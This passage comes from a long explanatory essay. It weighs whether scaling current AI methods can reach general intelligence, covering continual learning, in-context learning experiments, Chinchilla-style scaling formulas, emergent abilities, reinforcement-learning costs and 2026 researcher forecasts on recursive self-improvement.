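
The usual reply is that models already learn within a session. A model can pick up a new format or an invented language from material in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) without any change to its weights. If the window could hold six months of work, perhaps the weights wouldn't need to change.

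This works because the model stores a set of numbers for every token it reads, called the key-value cache, and uses them as it writes. Patel says Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens need about 320 gigabytes. The model's weights hold only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, some 35 million times less. Newer designs compress the cache, and Patel doesn't think memory is the fundamental obstacle. But he thinks compression is part of learning. People forget most of what happened at work but keep the intuitions, and he expects a model that keeps everything to generalise less well.

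Long contexts can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into the remark. If Amodei's explanation is right, training on longer contexts should help, but it would cost more.

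Stored notes take up much less room. Patel compares them to a relay of saxophone students, each of whom tries the instrument once and leaves the next beginner notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, but a lot of what an employee learns is more like "this client wants the invoice by Friday", which fits in a note. Notes seem likely to work when the model lacks only local facts, but not when it lacks the skill itself. Patel's argument depends heavily on which of these cases describes most jobs, and that is an empirical question.

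#### Changing the weights

The alternative is to keep training the model as it works. But gradient descent needs many examples, and one user produces few in a week. Patel gives one example of a commercial system that does learn this way, the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor. It handles more than 400 million requests a day and uses them all to learn one thing, which edits programmers accept.

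A method called on-policy self-distillation might let models learn more from less data. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher with extra context and a student without it. For example, the teacher could have a full week of work in its context. The student attempts a task, and training adjusts its weights so that the probabilities it assigns to each next token move closer to the teacher's. This gives a training signal at every token and doesn't require a way to check the final answer. One weakness is that after the student makes a mistake, the teacher is predicting how to continue an attempt it would never have produced. Patel mentions a possible fix, in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onward.

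Patel therefore treats continual learning as a problem researchers may well solve, and he describes what it might look like by the end of 2027. Others expected it to be easier from the start. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence the problem was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Another objection is that an inability to learn on the job isn't what limits models at most tasks, and that a little extra training would have fixed Patel's podcast tools.

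Patel would be wrong that models need new weights if a model with fixed weights, using only its context and notes, became as useful after six months as a good employee does. Doing well in the first week would not be enough, since he already grants that a model can do that.

### Sutskever, Hassabis and Lambert: a few more ideas

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning on the podcast in November 2025. But he saw it as part of a more basic problem, that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever said current models resemble the first, only more so. This would explain why a model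 that excels on difficult tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

In his account, AI research had an "age of scaling" from about 2020 to 2025, when companies could rely on a known recipe, and has now returned to an "age of research", with much bigger computers. A few days after the interview, he clarified that scaling the current approach would continue to bring improvements, but that something important would still be missing. Rising scores on nearly every benchmark are compatible with that view. A model would refute it if it came from enlarging the methods of 2025 and needed only as much practice as a human to master a range of unfamiliar skills.

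Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less sure that anything is missing. In December 2025 he said that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and could be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs on the level of the Transformer would be needed, and he has mentioned continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as weaknesses. That guess is hard to test, because companies add new ideas every year and people can argue about which were breakthroughs. The clearest evidence against it would be if larger versions of existing systems, trained the same way, no longer had these weaknesses.

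In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expects the work of building AI to speed up greatly. He predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips, because so much of this work is easy to measure. An agent can see at once whether a change increased the tokens processed per second or lowered the cost of an answer. Human engineers had already been cutting the cost of serving a model by 10 to 30% after its launch. Lambert also thinks that many of the practice environments companies buy for reinforcement learning are poor, and that this can be fixed.

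He doubts that any of it will make models "dramatically different in nature". Researchers who can run experiments faster still have to decide which ones to run, and he is prepared for a future in which models have no economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. He thinks Sutskever announced the age of research a little early, and that it is starting now because coding agents have made good execution easy and good ideas relatively more valuable.

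If an idea is missing and AI makes ideas much easier to test, researchers should find the missing one sooner. Lambert's forecast therefore depends on ideas remaining hard to find even when they are easy to test. The forecast would be wrong if heavily automated research produced a new training method that made models superhuman in, say, management or law.

### What surveys and panels found

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) suggests that many researchers shared these prominent individuals' doubts in early 2025. According to its final report, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

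Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students, according to AAAI (2025). Just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and slightly more than 55% chose reasoning, for example. The 76% may therefore come from fewer than 475 people, perhaps those with a particular interest in AGI.

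The question's wording is also ambiguous. TechSpot described it as being about "adding more computing power and data to current AI models", which sounds like pretraining, but "current AI approaches" could include much more. The study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as reasoning models were arriving, so two respondents could have given the same answer with different methods in mind. The study is good evidence that academic researchers were sceptical at the time, but weak evidence about the methods of late 2026.

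Marcus had considerable support in the same survey. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, and 24.8% put the share at three quarters or more. It is unclear what half of a system means here, or how respondents would classify a neural network that writes its own symbols.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, reached a more limited conclusion in its third report in November 2026. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who had also served on the AAAI panel, led the 12-person panel that wrote it. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the report's takeaways that scaling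 is now "running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier toward reasoning and test-time compute. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), new high-quality data is running short and computation for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

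This describes a cost ceiling on pretraining, and a much larger run that earned back its cost would be evidence against it. The panel doesn't claim that AI is close to a limit. It expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), published earlier by the same institute that houses AI100, says that AI capability "is not plateauing". It cites a rise from 60% to nearly 100% in one year on a test of fixing real software bugs. The two findings are compatible, because developers can run short of affordable data and still improve models by other means.

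## The case that current methods have no ceiling in sight

Defenders of scaling usually start from Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win "by a large margin". They add that language models already learn new things while they run and have passed many limits that critics announced. Defenders count reasoning training and test-time compute among current methods, and few still believe that pretraining alone will be enough.

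### The Bitter Lesson

Computer chess is one of Sutton's main examples. Before Deep Blue's victory in 1997, most researchers in the field were trying to give their programs a human understanding of the game. Afterward, as Sutton tells it, they protested that brute force had won this time but was not a general strategy. He describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount of computation, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to do better. But computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a hand-written component helps a system as much as ten times the computation would. If the price of computation halves every two years, a rival without the component can catch up for the same money in under seven years. By then the component may even be a hindrance, since its designers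 built it for a smaller system.

None of this refutes Chollet, who drew a different lesson from Deep Blue. Sutton's claim is about which methods end up performing best, not how much practice a system needs before it can do something new.

Sutton also doesn't think that language models follow from it, since they depend on text that people wrote. He has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build the kind of agent he favours instead. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world.

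Patel replied to Sutton in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. He also thinks imitation and reinforcement learning are more alike than Sutton suggests, because predicting the next token is like reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. A model can start by imitating people and then learn from results, which is roughly how reasoning training works. Patel expected language models to reach AGI first, but he conceded that the successors they then build would almost certainly follow Sutton's design.

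### Learning without changing the weights

The usual reply to Chollet and Patel is that models already learn within a session, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and that larger models gained more from the examples than smaller models did.

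With ordinary language, it's hard to tell whether a model has learned a task or recognised one from its training data. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) by training a Transformer from scratch on only numbers. Each prompt was a series of examples, and each example contained 20 random numbers and their weighted sum. The researchers drew 20 new secret weights for every prompt, and the Transformer had to predict each sum from the examples before it.

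They then froze the network and gave it prompts with secret weights it had never seen. Twenty examples are just enough to work out the 20 weights. The network's error fell almost as fast as that of least squares, the standard statistical method and the best possible one here. Memory can't explain this, because picking the closest of the roughly 32 million sets of weights seen in training would have given an error of around 0.2, on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1. The network's actual error after 40 examples was below 0.001.

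How can a frozen network learn anything? Von Oswald and colleagues gave a possible answer in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Attention is the operation that lets a Transformer combine information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to those that match the current one. They showed that a simplified attention layer can compute

```
prediction for x  =  r × sum over the examples of  yi × (xi · x)
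```

where each example has an input xi and an answer yi, and r is a constant. This is exactly the prediction that a simple linear model would make after one step of gradient descent on the examples. Take two examples, in which 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6, and a new input of 4. With r set to 1/5, the prediction is (3 × 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 × 4) / 5, or 12. The rule "multiply by 3" isn't stored in the network's weights. The network works it out from the prompt, and loses it when the prompt is gone. It is unclear how closely large language models follow this scheme.

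Chollet could fairly object that every prompt in the Garg experiment came from one narrow family. The network had practised on millions of weighted sums, so it already knew the kind of rule it was being tested on, even though the specific rule was new. A follow-up weakens this objection. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues varied how many different functions a network saw in training. When it had seen few, it treated every new function as if it were one of those. Above a threshold in the tens of thousands, it switched to a method that also worked on functions it had never seen. More varied data can therefore lead a network to learn a general method instead of memorising, at least within one family of tasks.

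Defenders of scaling are betting that the same thing happens across families, since text and practice problems contain so many kinds of task. Base models' poor ARC scores suggest that pretraining alone achieves little of this. Reasoning training helps a good deal, because a model that can write at length can propose a rule, check it against each example and try another if it fails. The model still loses the rule when the session ends, so in-context learning answers Chollet's objection better than Patel's.

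### Earlier limits and what became of them

The inductive argument is that critics have often said neural networks would be unable to do something, and the networks have often done it soon afterwards, so we should doubt the next such claim too. How much this proves depends on which claims we pick and on what overcame each limit.

In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an object on a table obviously moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering questions of this kind correctly. They had more pretraining and some tuning to follow instructions, but no contact with the physical world. This clearly supports scale against LeCun's specific prediction, but it doesn't address his wider argument about robots and cars.

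Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" two months later. He argued that the measures that improved with scale didn't capture real comprehension, and that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than its predecessors at exams, programming and following complicated instructions, again mostly through scale and tuning. The essay's forecast about returns was badly timed. But Marcus also complained that these systems were untrustworthy, and that stayed true for much longer, since GPT-4 still made things up.

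The reports of late 2024 came from inside the industry and were specifically about pretraining. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was very expensive and only a modest improvement.

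By then a new method, test-time compute, had taken over. Sequoia Capital, summarising an interview with Noam Brown and other developers of o1, suggested that it was a new dimension of scaling and might put the ceiling higher than people had thought. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, expected pretraining to bring diminishing returns in 2025 while reasoning drove progress. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals credited Gemini 3 partly to improved pretraining and saw "no walls in sight", although improving pretraining isn't the same as enlarging it.

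Lambert made a more recent and much more hedged claim in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), where he wrote that another big step for language models "is hard to imagine". He was sure they would master some tasks that year besides programming and operating computers through typed commands, but found it unclear which. Within six months, models had gone from scoring almost nothing to scoring high on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem. It's hard for outsiders to say what caused these gains. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, but according to 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown attributed at most 10% of the result to the multi-agent set-up and said the main cause was a strong general model. Mathematics is also a verifiable domain, where Lambert would expect models to do best.

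Brown expected fast progress and still underestimated it, as he recounts in the interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), subtitled "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI." He measures a mathematics problem by how long it takes a person, and estimated that the problems models could solve were getting about ten times longer each year. They went from 5-second school problems to 1-minute, 10-minute and finally 100-minute competition problems. Extrapolating from this, he expected a model to solve a Millennium Prize problem around 2028. Two weeks before it happened, a researcher at a leading lab bet him that it would take until after 2027.

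Most of the progress in the two cases from 2022 came from scale, and after 2024 it came from a new kind of training. The record is therefore decent evidence that AI will keep improving, but weaker evidence that the methods of any given year will be enough. It is also a biased sample, because people write more about the limits AI has overcome than about those that remain, such as LeCun's point that no car can drive itself everywhere.

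### The September 2026 discussion

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI systems could do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do that research even faster. Patel (2026) brought together three researchers to discuss it in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, and Charlie O'Neill runs model training at Baseten. All three have a commercial interest in current methods. Patel subtitled the conversation "We're nowhere near the ceiling", but the researchers didn't agree on everything.

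Much of their optimism comes from how well reinforcement learning has worked. Millidge said that models already generalise from it in practice. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the conversation, gives his explanation. Companies now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He estimates that this takes the model 80% of the way to its final form. Reinforcement learning then has a good starting point and a very clean signal, because the model learns only whether its own answer was right. That is a single bit of information, but a model that learns by copying a 10,000-token solution also has to match thousands of word choices that don't matter.

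Schulman's reason was that generalisation has surprised researchers before. In OpenAI's early days, some people felt that predicting the next word could never lead to intelligence, because the important parts of a text make up so little of the loss. A rough calculation shows why this was plausible. Suppose understanding the plot of a 100,000-token detective novel raises the probability a model gives to the culprit's name from 1/8 to 1/2 at the moment of the reveal. The loss on that token falls by 2 bits, but the average loss over the book falls by only 0.00002 bits per token. Pretraining worked even though one would expect noise to drown out such a small difference. Schulman finds it similarly surprising that training on verifiable tasks also helps with tasks that are harder to check. He didn't claim to know when such generalisation will occur, so his argument is more a reason to distrust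 confident pessimism than to be sure of success.

Patel noted that AI has had a fairly small effect on the economy so far, and compared AI to chess programs, whose Elo ratings rose steadily for decades. By the standard formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points, and one rated 400 above can expect 91%. A program that steadily gains 50 rating points a year goes from nearly always losing to nearly always beating the same opponent in 16 years. Millidge thought models were close to the human range in this sense, and that progress would have to level off very soon to prevent dramatic change. If nothing dramatic had happened by the mid-2030s, he would sooner suspect heavy regulation than a technical barrier.

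The analogy works less well for jobs than for chess, as Schulman's own remarks suggest. A job contains many tasks, and the one a model does worst can delay all the others. Models that write far more code than a person don't make people 100 times as productive, because the models still have poor judgement and can't check their own work well enough. Schulman described a cycle in which people greet a new model as AGI and then find after a month or so that it seems dumb, and he thought this might repeat more often than people expect.

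O'Neill had the deepest doubts about the methods themselves. He asked how far the current combination of a Transformer and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large enough, closing it might require replacing gradient descent or even neural networks, and he wasn't convinced that any number of language models could discover the replacement. He distinguished research that optimises a known target from open-ended research, in which nobody can specify the target beforehand. He considered OpenAI's bet on next-token prediction, made while DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games, a leap of human intuition.

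He was also cautious about continual learning. Patel had hoped that on-policy self-distillation might let a model learn on the job. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates, both on-policy distillation and ordinary fine-tuning make a model lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that it does less damage, but also can't add much new knowledge. Millidge agreed that a base model eventually saturates if you keep training it, which is why companies train new ones. The three expected the interval between new models to shrink from months to days and then hours, at which point continual learning would in effect be solved.

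These differences show up in their forecasts:

| Milestone | O'Neill | Millidge | Schulman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can do a remote office job | About 1 year, or 2 if it has to use a browser | 3 years | About 1 year, but better at some things than others |
| AI researchers become ten times as productive | 5 to 10 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| AI beats top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | 5 to 10 years | About 5 years | 3 to 4 years |

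(张 is inconsistent about O'Neill and the second milestone, and says elsewhere that all three found two years credible.) The main disagreement is about AI research. Schulman considers it relatively easy for AI because so much of it is code and mathematics. O'Neill thinks automating it would take continual learning and the ability to draw on very long contexts, so an AI that could do it could also do more or less everything else.

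### Why past success might not continue

O'Neill compares progress in language models to Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip followed a smooth trend for decades, but only because engineers kept finding new techniques as the old ones ran out. He thinks language models have followed the same pattern. Pretraining reached diminishing returns, reinforcement learning began a new curve, and together they looked like one straight line. If further progress now needs another new technique, the past trend doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one.

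Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the trend in much the same way but is less worried by it. On this view, each advance feels like a huge deal to the people who make it, and together the advances produce the steady trend. Further progress depends on whether researchers are still finding promising new ideas, so it would be a mistake to expect each new idea to speed progress up, or to expect progress to halt because the last idea is yielding less.

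There is some evidence that AI is already helping to produce the next advances in AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the last year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". But Anthropic commissioned the report and removed from the published version the evidence that METR found most useful, and benchmark scores may overstate progress in other work.

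Patel's change of mind shows how strong some people now find this argument. In November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he expects superintelligence by 2030, although he still thinks models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

Optimists have a record of mistakes too. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 many people warned loudly about AI risks that did not arrive on schedule. Optimists also like to accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, but Patel argued in December 2025 that moving them was partly justified. Models had passed tests of understanding and reasoning that many people once thought would be enough for AGI, yet they still couldn't do most office jobs. It was reasonable to conclude that the jobs required more than the tests had measured. These facts therefore count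 against old predictions of a limit, and also against old predictions of what would follow once models passed it.

### Whether "scaling" could ever fail

Critics also complain that defenders of scaling make their claim impossible to disprove by calling every new technique "scaling" once it works. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* asks where AI would be if researchers had said "we don't need anything else" three years earlier, before reasoning models and tool use.

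This is a good objection to the loosest version of the claim, that researchers will always find some way to turn more computation into better AI. Almost nothing could refute that version, except perhaps a long period without new ideas, which Redwood Research would treat as a warning. It is also a claim about researchers, so it would still be true if they replaced every method now in use.

McGrew named three ingredients, the Transformer, scaled pretraining and reasoning, and said that the fundamentals for the next decade or more were already in place. He would be wrong if, for example, continual learning turned out to need a fourth ingredient as important as those, rather than more training of the existing kinds. Google DeepMind isn't relying on either outcome. Hassabis has said that it puts about half of its effort into scaling and half into new ideas.

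## What scaling curves can and cannot predict

Supporters of scaling point out that loss has kept falling smoothly as computation has increased enormously, and critics reply that each further improvement takes many times more computation than the last. Both are right, but loss curves measure how well a base model predicts text, and the dispute is about what models can learn to do. Researchers have also fitted curves for reasoning training, test-time compute and overall benchmark performance. These curves are more relevant to the dispute but are based on much less evidence.

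### The two founding results

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they reported that the loss on unseen text followed a power law in each of three quantities, the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, as long as the other two were not limiting it. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

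Under a power law, multiplying the scale by a fixed factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Here, doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes. The exponent for computation was even smaller, at 0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation.

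For two years, developers followed the advice of Kaplan's team to put most of any extra computation into bigger networks. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and was trained on about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

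Two careful teams fitted smooth curves and gave conflicting advice. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work traced the conflict to details such as which parameters to count and how to tune the smallest models.

### The formula, worked through

Hoffmann's team fitted this formula for the loss of a base model:

```
L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b
```

L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A / N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B / D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The researchers fitted the five constants E, A, B, a and b to their measurements. They measured loss in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

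Their published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Here is what they give for Chinchilla, and for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text:

```
                     E      size    data     L
Chinchilla          1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94
Ten times both      1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81
```

The larger model takes about 100 times the computation. The reducible part of the loss, which is everything except E, falls by half, from about 0.25 to 0.12, but the total loss falls by only 6%. Halving the reducible part again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in computation.

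This small difference adds up over a passage because the loss is an average per token. With a loss 0.12 nats lower, the larger model gives a typical 1,000-token passage a probability about 10^53 times higher. That figure doesn't show whether the larger model is noticeably better at any task.

The constants are also less certain than they first appeared. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The reported error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The new constants put E at 1.82 and Chinchilla's reducible loss at 0.16 instead of 0.25, which shrinks the apparent room for improvement by more than a third. The main lesson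 holds, since the same hundredfold step still cuts the reducible loss by a little over half.

### Why the floor is not a limit on ability

E measures how unpredictable text is. No reader, however intelligent, can know which of two synonyms a writer will choose, or the next digit of a stranger's phone number. To get its loss down to E, a model would have to predict everything else as accurately as the preceding text allows, including the next line of a proof and the result of an experiment from a description of its method. A model that did this might be extraordinarily capable, so reaching E would not necessarily mean hitting the ceiling that sceptics have in mind.

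The smoothness of the curve doesn't help supporters much either. The loss is an average over text like the training text, and problems that people rarely write about contribute almost nothing to it. A model could fail at all of these problems while its loss fell as predicted. Kaplan and colleagues did find that the loss on books and Wikipedia fell along with the loss on web pages, apart from a roughly constant penalty. This is evidence that the improvement carries over to other text, but books and encyclopedia articles are not very different from what is on the web. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that smooth progress on the loss might hide large changes in ability, much as steady economic growth can hide which inventions are behind it.

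The same paper contains an early attempt to locate a ceiling. Two of its power laws, extended far enough, cross at a loss of about 1.7 nats and contradict each other beyond that point. Kaplan's team conjectured that Transformer language models might reach their best possible performance there, although they called the numbers highly uncertain. The crossing point is at about 9 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, only one and a half times what DeepMind used for Chinchilla two years later. Developers have since used far more computation than that, and their models kept getting better. The conjecture failed because it depended on the advice about model size that Hoffmann's team overturned. But most claims about future ceilings are made the same way, by extending fitted lines well beyond the data.

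### From loss to what a model can do

To forecast ability from scale, researchers need a second curve that links the loss to task scores, and that link is much harder to predict.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. GPT-3 models, for instance, got almost no three-digit additions right until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted this rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

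One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed building a different kind of network. Google's PaLM then beat chance with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters. Greater scale had overcome what looked like a limit of the method. This one case doesn't show that every flat curve will eventually rise, and OpenAI's alternative design might have worked with less computation.

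#### The argument over metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p^5:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Digits right, on average | Whole answer right |
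|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 77% |

A model's accuracy on each digit of an arithmetic answer improves steadily as it gets larger, but scoring only whole answers makes this look like failure followed by sudden success. When Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the jumps disappeared. With more test questions, they found that even the small models were slightly better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

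This explains many of the cases but probably not all of them. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that some jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, where small errors can't add up over a long answer. Schaeffer replies that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing, because a model gets credit only when it gives the right option the highest probability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested that reply by measuring the probability a model gave to the right option on MMLU and a Chinese counterpart. The scores still turned upward at a particular level of pretraining loss.

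Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, considers four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Schaeffer's criterion divides the total range by the median step, which gives 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

A flat ARC score can hide progress because ARC gives no credit for a grid with one wrong cell, so researchers should check partial credit before concluding that a model has stopped improving. But all-or-nothing marking often reflects what users need, since a program with one fatal bug doesn't run.

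#### How often the link holds

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how regularly scores improved as the loss fell. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On others, the scores were too noisy to fit a curve to, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse. The result also depended on the set-up. A test of everyday common sense gave an irregular curve in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. Most of the models were small by commercial standards, and the researchers acknowledge that better methods may make predictions more reliable.

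The relationship between loss and ability is much tighter when the training data stay the same: two models with the same loss then tend to have the same abilities, even if one is larger or has a different design. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found this in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. On every task, the results fell along a single curve, whether the researchers repeated the training text or added paraphrases of it. So a developer who keeps the data fixed can use the loss to choose between designs. The loss is a poorer guide when the data change, and developers change their data with nearly every model.

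Some researchers skip the loss and fit task scores directly to computation. Researchers at Apple did this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), where the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law as long as the ratio of text to parameters stayed the same. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses a formula with a floor, like Hoffmann's:

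```
-log(pass rate) = E0 + C0 / C^a
```

C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, and the pass rate is the share of problems the model solves within a given number of attempts. E0, C0 and a are fitted constants that change with the number of attempts. E0 would set a ceiling on ability at the task, whereas the E in Hoffmann's formula does not. If E0 were 0.1, the pass rate could never exceed about 90%, however large the base model.

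### What reasoning training and test-time compute cost

Scaling curves for reasoning models usually plot the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the computation used. A straight line means each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of percentage points. A rising line must eventually flatten, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

Test-time compute is the easier of the two to analyse, at least when a model simply makes many separate attempts. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) fits curves of this type, which relate the success rate to the number of attempts, k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is

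```
1 - (1 - p)^k
```

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred, and nearly 100% in a thousand. More attempts don't help if the chance on each one is zero. A benchmark contains both kinds of problem, so the average score rises gradually with more attempts until only the impossible problems are left. The calculation also assumes that the right answer can be picked out from a thousand candidates, which is easy only in domains where answers can be checked. Letting a model reason for longer in a single attempt is more flexible than repeated attempts, since the model can detect and fix its own mistakes.

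Training a model to reason has a longer-lasting benefit than giving it more computation at test time, but it seems to need much more computation for the same gain. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's published benchmark results. He concludes that a gain that takes 100 times the computation at test time typically takes 10,000 times the computation in reinforcement learning. He argues that companies could make such increases at first only because they started from a very low base.

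For example, suppose a company uses 100 units of computation on pretraining and 1 on reasoning training. Multiplying the reasoning training by 100 raises the total from 101 units to 200, which is less than double. Multiplying it by 100 again raises the total to 10,100, about 50 times as much. The two steps together make up Ord's factor of 10,000, and nearly all of the added computation comes from the second.

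Ord also thinks that most of the benefit of reasoning training comes from teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought. If so, users pay for the improvement every time they ask a question, whereas a company pays for a better base model mostly once. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he connects the problem to the way reinforcement learning works. Pretraining gives the network something to learn from at every token, but a reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens to earn a single mark of right or wrong. (Beren Millidge's point that this mark is a very clean signal is a partial answer.)

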